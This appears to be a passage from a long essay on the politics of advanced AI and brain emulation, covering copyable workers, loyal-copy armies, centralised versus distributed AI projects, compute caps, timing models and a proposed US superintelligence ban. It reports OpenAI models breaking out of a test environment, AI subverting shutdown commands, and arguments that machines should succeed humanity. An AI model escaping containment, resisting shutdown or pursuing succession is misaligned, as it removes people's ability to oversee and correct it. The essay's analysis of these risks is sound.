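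This market also selects for emulations that are willing to work long hours. Suppose two emulations rent identical hardware, and one is willing to work 60 hours a week while the other wants to stop at 40. Once competition has lowered pay until 60 hours of work just covers the rent, 40 hours covers only two thirds of it. The second emulation runs out of money, and copies of the first replace it.

Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy might double every month or so. Many ems would exist for only a few hours, to do one job. Humans would no longer earn wages and would live off their investments.

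*Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that humans would do quite well if they owned some capital and nobody stole it or tricked them out of it. But the poorer half of humanity owns only about 2 percent of the world's wealth. People with capital would depend on courts and police to protect it, and emulated minds would soon be able to do those jobs too.

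Critics have attacked several of Hanson's assumptions, including that ems arrive before comparably capable AI. A comment in *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* calls it very unlikely that emulations will ever matter economically. That objection looks much stronger now that AI is doing research and human emulation is decades away. Hanson also assumes that engineers can copy brains but not redesign them much. If engineers could redesign brains, they could make willing workers instead of searching for them. Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan thought that owners would choose docile people to scan and treat the copies as slaves.

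Most of this criticism does not undermine the prediction about wages, because the prediction applies to any worker that a company can copy for the price of hardware, including an AI system. Wages would hold up better where people wanted a human to do the work or where the law restricted copying.

### Armies of loyal copies

Hanson's ems compete with one another. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asks what would happen if copies of the same person worked together instead. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, as worker bees do for the hive.

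Such a group would be extremely productive because it could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start another. Ordinary emulations would try to escape deletion, but members of a superorganism would accept it, perhaps because they agreed with Parfit that continuity matters more than identity, or because they felt like soldiers dying for their country. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of the hardware, Shulman expects superorganisms to drive out workers who care mainly about themselves.

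A ruler could use the same method to produce loyalty, by testing copies of one candidate in staged situations, inspecting their software, and keeping the version that never wavered. Experience might still make a copy less loyal, so the ruler would replace each one after a short time with a fresh copy of the saved version. Copies could then staff an entire army, police force and bureaucracy.

Suppose a ruler has one loyal surveillance expert and runs 10,000 copies of that expert's mind at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies would do a million person-years of work each year. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, for a population of 16 million. The copies could do about eleven times as much work, and none would be likely to defect.

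The ruler would need a lot of hardware, though. If one emulation at human speed took about a thousand of today's best AI chips, 10,000 copies running 100 times faster would take a billion. The people who made the chips and supplied the electricity could refuse to help, at least until machines replaced them. Much police work also couldn't be done 100 times faster, because suspects would still live at ordinary speed. And any trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the others.

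Hanson was unconvinced, and replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. One of his doubts, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, is whether anyone can easily separate a mind's values from the rest of it. If not, teaching a copy something new could also change its loyalties. Replacing the copy with the original would restore the loyalty but erase what the copy had learned. Shulman suggests saving a new version after each round of training, which preserves what the copy learned but requires the ruler to test for loyalty again.

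AI systems already resemble Shulman's workers in that a company can run enormous numbers of copies of one model, and new conversations usually start from the same saved state. A ruler therefore wouldn't have to wait for brain emulation to get a workforce that never builds up grievances.

Shulman says that a superorganism's identical officials could enforce a liberal democratic constitution as reliably as a dictator's rule. Two hostile states could also form joint inspection teams from both sides' copies and reset them regularly, so neither side would need to fear that inspectors would take its military secrets home. But loyal copies could also make war easier. In one of his examples, a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers. Ordinary people would find those losses appalling, but a superorganism could regard them as routine deletion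 and make new copies afterwards.

### One project or many

Governments could try to prevent accidents by allowing only one closely supervised project to develop superintelligence. Fewer teams would cut corners and thieves would have fewer models to steal, but whoever controlled the project would have no rival.

Whether one AI project or five would be safer depends on the chances of accident and abuse, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each project has a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic accident, five independent projects have a combined risk of about 23 percent. Suppose the controllers of a sole project have a 15 percent chance of abusing their power, compared with 3 percent overall for five projects that check one another. The total risk is then about 19 percent with one project and 25 percent with five. But if the chance of abuse by a sole project is 25 percent, its total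 risk rises to 29 percent and five projects look safer. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to settle the choice this way. The accident risks also would not be independent, because companies that train their models in similar ways will make similar mistakes.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs whether to centralise Western AGI development. A single project would end racing between Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up. If the project existed to beat China, politicians would also find it harder to pause at the crucial moment. It might protect its secrets better, but they would attract more determined thieves. Forethought concluded, with little confidence, that centralising was probably a mistake because it would concentrate power.

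A government could limit the power of a single AI project by banning it from lobbying and letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that such limits would last once the project was powerful. Competing companies sell their best systems because they need the money, but a project without competitors would make its best systems available only while the policy lasted.

Andy Konwinski argues for openness in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He objects that a few companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on frontier AI and what the rest of society may see. Freely available models are one remedy, but Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* acknowledges that they also reach people who want to do harm. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* deliberately presents only the case against developing AI in a single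 project, yet even it concedes that spreading development out may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

An accident could also concentrate power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 60 percent of the experts surveyed said that a serious accident or the nationalisation of a leading AI company would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. People who want to keep AI widely spread therefore have their own reason to care about safety.

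In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed attempt to escape the dilemma, a scenario called *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly at about the same level. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work.

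Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo admits his audience probably won't listen, but thinks it is still worth saying what would be good.

The openness is also risky. One commenter on *AI 2040* fears that somebody will publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wants to confine advanced knowledge to vetted researchers and place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another replies that both governments would then know the method, and each could secretly use it. Secrecy would keep the method from everyone else, but it would also give two governments the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

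*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes separating the development of AI from its oversight instead. Public, private and open-source developers would compete, while central bodies with the power to demand evidence would watch for catastrophic risks. Governments and citizens would also have public computing facilities, so they would not depend entirely on companies. This is better than relying on one project or leaving many developers unsupervised, because inspectors who can stop a dangerous system don't need to own one. Courts and legislatures would still need to oversee the inspectors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions.

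Dividing power this way works only while progress is fairly slow. If capability doubles every month, a lead of a few months makes one of five equal companies much more capable than the others, and inspectors will be examining outdated systems. Limiting the gap between what companies use internally and what the public can use would help. Even a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan supports such a limit in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. But unless companies also have to slow down their internal work, the limit can push them to release systems before testing them properly.

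## The ethical case for limits and the case against them

People who agree about the dangers can still disagree about limits, because slower progress would give inspectors and rivals time to keep up with the leading AI company but would also delay any cures superintelligence might bring.

Anthony Aguirre makes the main case for limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He wants governments to "close the Gates" to superintelligence and the most capable kind of AGI until people know how to control them, while companies go on building most other kinds of AI.

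### Why Aguirre targets a combination of three abilities

Aguirre takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system acts without much supervision. A general one handles many kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for. An intelligent one, in his sense, matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at expert level but does nothing else. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was general but needed constant direction.

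When Aguirre wrote, only humans combined all three to a high degree. He thinks this combination would let a machine replace a whole person instead of taking over some of their tasks. The combination also removes the usual means of control. If a brilliant system only answers questions, a person still decides whether to act on the answers. An autonomous system that can only drive can't plan a way around its owner.

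Aguirre thinks trying to control a superintelligence would be hopeless. He compares the person in charge to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not follow the business or notice when somebody changed the bylaws. The comparison exaggerates, because people, unlike ferns, can set up alarms and hire auditors. It fits a system vastly more intelligent than us better than one that is only somewhat more intelligent.

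Aguirre would still allow what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three abilities or comes with guaranteed human control. Biologists could keep AlphaFold, which took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Engineers could combine several limited systems, with people checking what passes between them. He admits that cures would take longer this way and calls the delay "a real cost".

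The boundary is hard to maintain because a very capable general adviser becomes an agent once somebody connects it to software that carries out its advice. Companies have since done this on a large scale. Today's leading models can finish tasks that take a skilled person a day, so they plausibly count as strong in all three abilities by Aguirre's definitions. A law that would have blocked such systems in March 2025 would now have to restrict products people already use, and Aguirre warned that a system is exceedingly difficult to withdraw after its release.

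### Compute caps, liability and risk tiers

Under Aguirre's first measure, compute accounting, developers would report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, a speed that takes roughly a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips. The count would include all the compute that went into the model, so a company that trained a small model on a large one's answers would have to add the large model's compute.

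Governments would then cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any model had used at the time, and operation at 10²⁰ FLOP a second. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs at most 10¹⁶ FLOP a second to produce text as fast as a person thinks, so the second cap would let it run about 10,000 times faster. But he also estimates that o3, an early reasoning model, needed around 10²⁰ FLOP a second to solve puzzles at human speed, so the cap would stop it from going faster.

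Enforcement would rely on the chips. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Each chip could contain a lock that stops it from working unless a regulator regularly renews its permission. Regulators could also check where a chip is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

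Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three abilities strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Courts already treat explosives this way. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. These liability rules could start quickly, but the threat of damages does little to prevent a disaster so severe that no court would remain to award them. Aguirre therefore wants regulation to follow, in five tiers.

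| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three abilities | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
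| RT-4 | Above either cap | Banned until countries agree to raise the cap | Banned until countries agree to raise the cap |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level.

The caps would become less effective as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a finding that the compute needed to achieve the same result in image recognition has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable systems, an ability that now takes 100 times the permitted compute would fit under the cap in five years. Regulators could lower the cap, but then it would cover more and more ordinary computers. Aguirre accepts this and sees the caps as a way to gain time.

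Although he designed the caps for AI, they could also affect uploads. The lowest estimate for emulating a human brain, 10¹⁸ calculations a second, equals his reporting threshold. An emulation that needed 10²² would exceed the speed cap a hundredfold. If the law counted it as an AI system, it could run at only a hundredth of human speed.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known earlier proposal of this kind, and his went further. He became anxious about new technology after meeting Kurzweil in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity, and he called for "relinquishment", or giving up research on technologies that could copy themselves. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight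 were the better answer. His reply is stronger against Joy than against Aguirre, because a government can find a giant data centre much more easily than it can stop people from learning something.

### The argument from consent

Aguirre complains that AI companies have left nearly all of humanity out of the decision. His complaint suggests this argument:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death or lasting subjection without their consent.
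2. Building AGSI would expose everyone to such a risk.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. So it is wrong to build AGSI.

Many AI developers accept the second premise. Aguirre notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. He supports the third premise with polls in which large majorities want slower, more careful development.

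The first premise is too broad. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and if everybody had to agree, one person could veto a power station. We accept these risks because they are small, most people benefit from cars and electricity, elected legislatures set the rules, and victims can claim compensation. AGSI might benefit everyone too, but the risk may be large, no legislature has approved it, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate.

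A narrower and more plausible premise is that a risk this large needs approval from institutions that answer to the people who bear it. This supports a halt until those institutions approve, which might be quite soon. It also leaves a practical problem, since the US Congress cannot consent on behalf of Kenyans.

Defenders of AGSI can add that nobody has asked the sick to consent to a delay. Failing to save people is usually less serious than endangering them, but a government that forbids others to develop a cure does more than fail to help.

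The argument is weak against uploading itself, because adults can consent to risks to themselves. It does apply to companies that would copy people without permission, and to uploading on a scale that would threaten other people's livelihoods or safety.

### The argument from irreversibility

1. If a choice could permanently harm everyone, and waiting would keep the choice open, people should wait until they understand the risk much better.
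2. Losing control to AGSI could permanently harm everyone.
3. Waiting would keep the choice open.
4. So people should wait.

Aguirre says that if we wait until AGSI is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That may be true of a five-year wait. After a fifty-year wait, humanity could still choose to build AGSI, but most people who are now over forty would be dead, and their deaths would be irreversible too.

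The first premise also needs a stopping point, because someone can always say we don't understand the risk well enough yet. Aguirre's is the standard engineers meet in other dangerous fields, a figure for the probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. No one can give such a figure for a large neural network today. The argument is therefore strong while research is making the risk clearer, but weaker if years pass and nobody learns much.

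Destructive uploading is also irreversible, but it happens to one person at a time, so a society that regretted the first hundred uploads could stop before the next. It would face the same problem as with AGSI only if uploads became powerful enough to prevent that.

### The argument from self-government

The previous two arguments concern what might go wrong. This one applies even if AGSI works as its makers hope.

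1. Governing themselves is valuable to people, apart from whether they govern well.
2. If AGSI made the important decisions and people could not take them back, people would no longer govern themselves.
3. So even a kind and wise AGSI would cost people something valuable.

An empire might run a colony better than the inhabitants would, with honest courts and lower taxes. Many of the inhabitants would still want independence, even if they understood these benefits. Aguirre says that people in the care of superintelligent machines would be "spoiled children".

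People already leave many decisions to judges, central banks and doctors, but they can ask for reasons, appoint different judges and change the law. The computer scientist Richard Sutton raises a harder objection, that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons or even over their own governments. A farmer in a dictatorship has little self-government to lose, but that is a poor reason to take votes away from people who have them, and it would be better to give him one too.

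The argument identifies a loss but doesn't show that it outweighs everything else. A parent with a dying child might reasonably give up every future election for a cure. People might vote to let machines govern, and Aguirre would allow this after a worldwide discussion. But the vote would also bind people not yet born, who would need a way to repeal it, and nobody could promise them one with AGSI.

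For uploading, the argument counts against operators who control the uploaded people they run and against armies of loyal copies, but not against uploads who have the same rights as everyone else.

### The argument against mastery

The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind such projects. Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, wrote about genetic enhancement and did not discuss AI or uploading. He worries that people who engineer their children's traits lose the ability to accept what they did not choose. In his view, loving parents accept their children as gifts and "not as objects of our design", as he writes in *The Case against Perfection*. Extended to minds and death, his objection becomes:

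1. Good character includes accepting some of life as it comes.
2. People who try to design superior minds or abolish death refuse to accept life as it comes.
3. So these projects show a fault of character, even if they succeed and harm nobody.

Sandel's call to accept life as it comes is hard to reconcile with medicine, since doctors refuse to do so every day. He approves of medicine because it restores health, but it is unclear whether slowing a 90-year-old's decline restores health or improves on nature. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) criticises objections of this kind and denies that greater abilities or longer healthy lives would undermine human dignity. Motives also vary, and a woman who uploads herself to see her grandchildren grow up may have no wish to master anything.

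Sandel's objection fits uploading better than AGSI, especially if customers plan to edit their personalities and keep backups in case they die. It also fits a ruler who wants to use AGSI for total control. But someone who builds a machine that nobody can control is giving up mastery, and his fault is recklessness. The objection is the weakest of the four arguments as a basis for law, because free societies rarely ban a vice that harms nobody.

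In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the writer Erik Hoel proposes a simpler goal, making sure that "humanity remains human", which he thinks most people care about and most futurists neglect. This goal covers both AGSI and uploading without accusing anyone of a vice. But someone would have to decide which changes make a person less human, and replacing parts of the body need not do so, as people with artificial hips and pacemakers show.

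### Bostrom's case for moving fairly soon

People who call for waiting often overlook how dangerous ordinary life is. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers what would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations.

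In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. AGSI would either kill everyone immediately or reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance of catastrophe, launching AGSI gives the average person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. If better medicine added only 20 years to the original 40, x would have to be below 33 percent.

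These limits compare launching now with never launching. A developer could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. For this choice, Bostrom derives the best waiting time, t, in years:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe now and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m before AGSI (0.025) and n afterwards (0.0007). If the fraction in square brackets is below 1, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

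| Risk now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 15 months |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 20 months |

The longest wait, nine years, is in the middle column, because a short wait is enough if the risk falls very quickly, and waiting achieves little if it falls very slowly. The left-hand column is hard to accept, since it favours launching immediately despite an even chance of killing everyone. Bostrom knows that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. When he allows for this caution, and for people who care less about the distant future, the waits usually get longer, but most are still no more than a few years.

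Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building AGSI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Aguirre disagrees because a finished system is a target for theft and its owners would be under enormous pressure to use it. Recent experience supports Aguirre's view, since AI companies use new models in their own research within weeks.

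The old, the sick and the poor would gain more than others from launching superintelligence early, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving them priority would therefore mean launching sooner. Bostrom responds to some people's view that nobody needs much more than 70 years of life by citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

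But not all older people share Bostrom's conclusion. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the push to accelerate AI "abhorrent" in the circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*).

Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. Each patient can decide whether to have an operation, but AGSI would affect everybody, including those who refused it.

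He does not claim that his models justify a particular policy. He warns that governments could carry out a pause badly, even if it would be good in theory. They might exempt the military, which would move the work to the people least open about it. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so progress could jump when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent out of habit.

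### What a year's delay costs and gains

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the assumptions. About 0.7 percent of living people die each year. Suppose AGSI would either end these deaths immediately or kill everyone, and the risk that it kills everyone is 20 percent. If developers launch it now, each living person has an 80 percent chance of being saved. If they wait a year, 99.3 percent of people will still be alive to benefit. If the risk has fallen to 19 percent by then, the chance of being saved is 0.993 × 0.81, or 80.4 percent, and the delay was worthwhile. If the risk has fallen only to 19.5 percent, the chance is 79.9 percent, and launching immediately would have been better. For people alive now, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points multiplied by the chance that a launch now would succeed. The required cut is about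 0.7 points if the current risk is low, 0.56 if it is 20 percent and 0.35 if it is 50 percent.

If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting remains worthwhile for eleven years, until the risk is about 6 percent. Bostrom's formula gave eight months for the same case. Nearly all the difference comes from the death rate. He uses 2.5 percent a year, which spreads deaths evenly over the average person's future, while the real rate is now much lower because so many people are young. That rate would rise as they aged, so the right wait is somewhat shorter than eleven years, but still far longer than eight months.

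The required cut in risk is also smaller if the cures are doubtful or if future generations count. The figures below are for a low starting risk. The third is based on years of life, and the others are based on lives.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AGSI would end such deaths, and only living people count | 0.7 points |
| There is a one-in-five chance that the cures work | 0.14 points |
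| The cures work but add only 20 years to each life | 0.23 points |
| The cures work, and everyone born in the next 1,000 years counts too | 0.04 points |

In the third row, a person who dies during the delay loses 20 extra years of life, while a victim of catastrophe loses those 20 and the 40 they could already expect. The last row assumes that births continue at today's rate of about 130 million a year. That is 130 billion people over a thousand years, almost 16 times as many as are alive today. A catastrophe would prevent all of those lives, while a year's delay need not prevent any.

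Slow clinical trials would not change the first row. Even if trials delayed the cures until ten years after AGSI arrived, launching AGSI a year earlier would still bring the cures a year earlier. Tool AI would change the row, because any cure that doctors could get without AGSI would no longer be a reason to hurry.

The last row depends on whether possible people matter, which philosophers dispute. Some think that nobody is wronged by never being born. Those who count future people as much as present people can justify very long delays, as Bostrom argued in 2003. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he wrote that he had left this side of the question for later work that "might never get done".

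Some reasons for caution remain even if future people are left out. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that ordinary people also want the world to survive and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, which his count of life-years leaves out. His argument is a good reason to oppose a permanent ban if the cures are likely, but a poor reason to hurry while each year of research makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely.

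### Whether better minds should succeed us

A few researchers would welcome a future that belonged to machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he thought this would be good. *Milenarismo tecnológico* (Diéguez, 2001) recounts his view that intelligent robots would be our children in every way that mattered and would take with them everything we consider important. By 1999 his forecast was gentler. The Futurist (1999) describes a long, comfortable retirement for humanity, possibly as pets or like animals in a nature reserve.

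Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, has given the view its clearest recent defence. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will go on from human-level intelligence to superintelligence.
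4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people, and he thinks we should be proud of this. Living things have so far copied themselves without understanding how they work, and he welcomes a coming "age of design" in which minds understand and redesign minds. He thinks we can choose whether to treat AI systems as our offspring or as strangers.

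The first and last steps are weaker than they look. Countries don't need a world government to limit a technology that depends on a handful of chip companies. The cleverest people rarely run countries, so intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Diéguez adds that robots could displace us only if they wanted to preserve and multiply themselves, could manage without people, and needed largely the same resources as we do. It wasn't obvious in 2001 that any of these conditions would hold, but the last is more plausible now that data centres compete with households for electricity.

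An inevitable event is not necessarily a good one. Everyone dies, but people still look both ways before crossing the road. Patel told Sutton that calling AI our offspring offers little reassurance, because we would also worry about handing power to a future generation of human Nazis. Sutton replied that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad. Patel answered that Russians unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted.

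Sutton has a better argument about how we treat machines. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton told a conference in 2023 that it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. If such systems can suffer or have interests of their own, he may be right. But that possibility could equally be a reason not to create them, since nobody is obliged to hand the future to beings that don't exist yet.

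At the same event, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history has almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Aguirre's counterexample is the Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, wholly or partly because of our ancestors. The evidence about the Neanderthals is uncertain, but people have certainly wiped out many other animal species, usually without meaning to.

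The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander could accept AI replacing humanity, depending on what the AI was like. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) contrasts robots that make art, argue about philosophy and remember us fondly, which he could accept as successors, with a machine that turns the galaxy into paper clips and feels nothing. But if AI systems are not conscious, handing them the universe might leave nobody to enjoy it. He doesn't expect merging with machines to help for long, because teams of chess grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for only about ten years, and now the human adds nothing.

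Alexander also imagines a fleet of more advanced aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth. He bets that even Google's co-founder Larry Page, who once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, would want us to fight back. The example shows that superior minds would have no right to replace us by force. But it doesn't count against a peaceful succession in which people gradually chose to have fewer children and left more to machines.

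Sutton accepts much of this. He told Patel that some successions would turn out badly and that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". A critic who calls him a successionist agrees, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, that people should choose their future deliberately. But change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and they can't refuse a superintelligence that a company has already built and nobody can switch off. Sutton's condition is therefore a reason to stop companies from building one before the public has agreed.

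## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. Well over 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

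The Statement has no legal force and sets no measure for either condition, so people could argue for years about whether agreement among 70 percent of AI researchers counts as a consensus. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, would turn a similar prohibition into American law. The ban would be permanent, with no conditions for lifting it, though a later Congress could repeal it.

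### What polls have found

Alongside the Statement, the institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 percent includes both people who want to wait for proof and people who want a permanent ban, so it is stronger evidence of support for the Statement than for the bill.

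In January 2025, YouGov asked about 2,300 British adults a question closer to what the bill proposes, and 60 percent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. Groups that campaign for limits on AI commissioned both polls. Support might well be lower if a question mentioned delayed cures or competition from China.

Data centres are a more familiar worry. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) cites a recent poll that found Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effects on the environment. Sanders had already addressed that issue in March with the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill that would stop new construction until Congress passes an AI safety law.

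### The pause and the new department

To justify their bill, the sponsors cite the July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, and promises made by AI companies. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate their technology safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, none of them has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Each company now decides for itself whether it has reached that point, and the bill would give that decision to the government.

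The bill would immediately impose a temporary pause on advanced AI systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Aguirre would only require developers to report models at that threshold, and his cap on training is 100 times higher. OpenAI probably used about twice the bill's threshold to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the threshold in about a month. AlphaFold used only a tiny fraction of that computation, so a lot of scientific AI could continue.

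The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, for example, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. Politicians who dislike a regulator often try to keep it short of staff. Understaffing this department would prolong the pause, so AI companies would have good reason to help it open quickly. They would have equally good reason to lobby for weak rules.

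After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also use export controls and seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

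The bill would move much of the control from company executives to a cabinet secretary. Voters cannot replace the head of OpenAI, but they can replace the president who appoints the secretary. However, a president could use the department to approve a friendly company's models and delay a rival's. The bill provides for a board of independent experts, but only to advise.

The ban may also fail to cover the armed forces. The sponsors' summary says that no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence, and American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. Unless the law clearly names the military, military lawyers could argue that the ban does not apply to the Pentagon. A ban that exempted the military would leave fewer projects that could lose control of a superintelligence, but it would give whoever commanded the military's project a monopoly.

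### How the definition changed

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition included any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system that matches human performance is AGI, so a ban based on this definition would also cover AGI. The press release from the same day used a narrower phrase, "surpass human intelligence".

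The bill introduced on 23 September is also narrower. By Stan's account of the text, it covers only systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

A U.S. Senate bill from a year earlier, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, uses similar wording. The bill, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Its definition requires two more traits, so it covers fewer systems.

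| | How good the system must be | At how many tasks | What else it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Nothing |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | As good as humans, or easy to make so | A broad range | Nothing |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Better than humans | Most | Nothing |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | As good as humans, or easy to make so | Most | Work alone for long periods, and potentially change itself to escape control |

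The change from "match" to "beat" answers much of the objection that the sponsors confuse AGI with superintelligence, but not all of it. A system slightly better than people at 51 tasks out of 100 would legally be a superintelligence, though hardly any specialist would call it one.

### Whether the ban would cover models already on sale

On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If it did qualify, the bill as summarized that day would have made Astra illegal.

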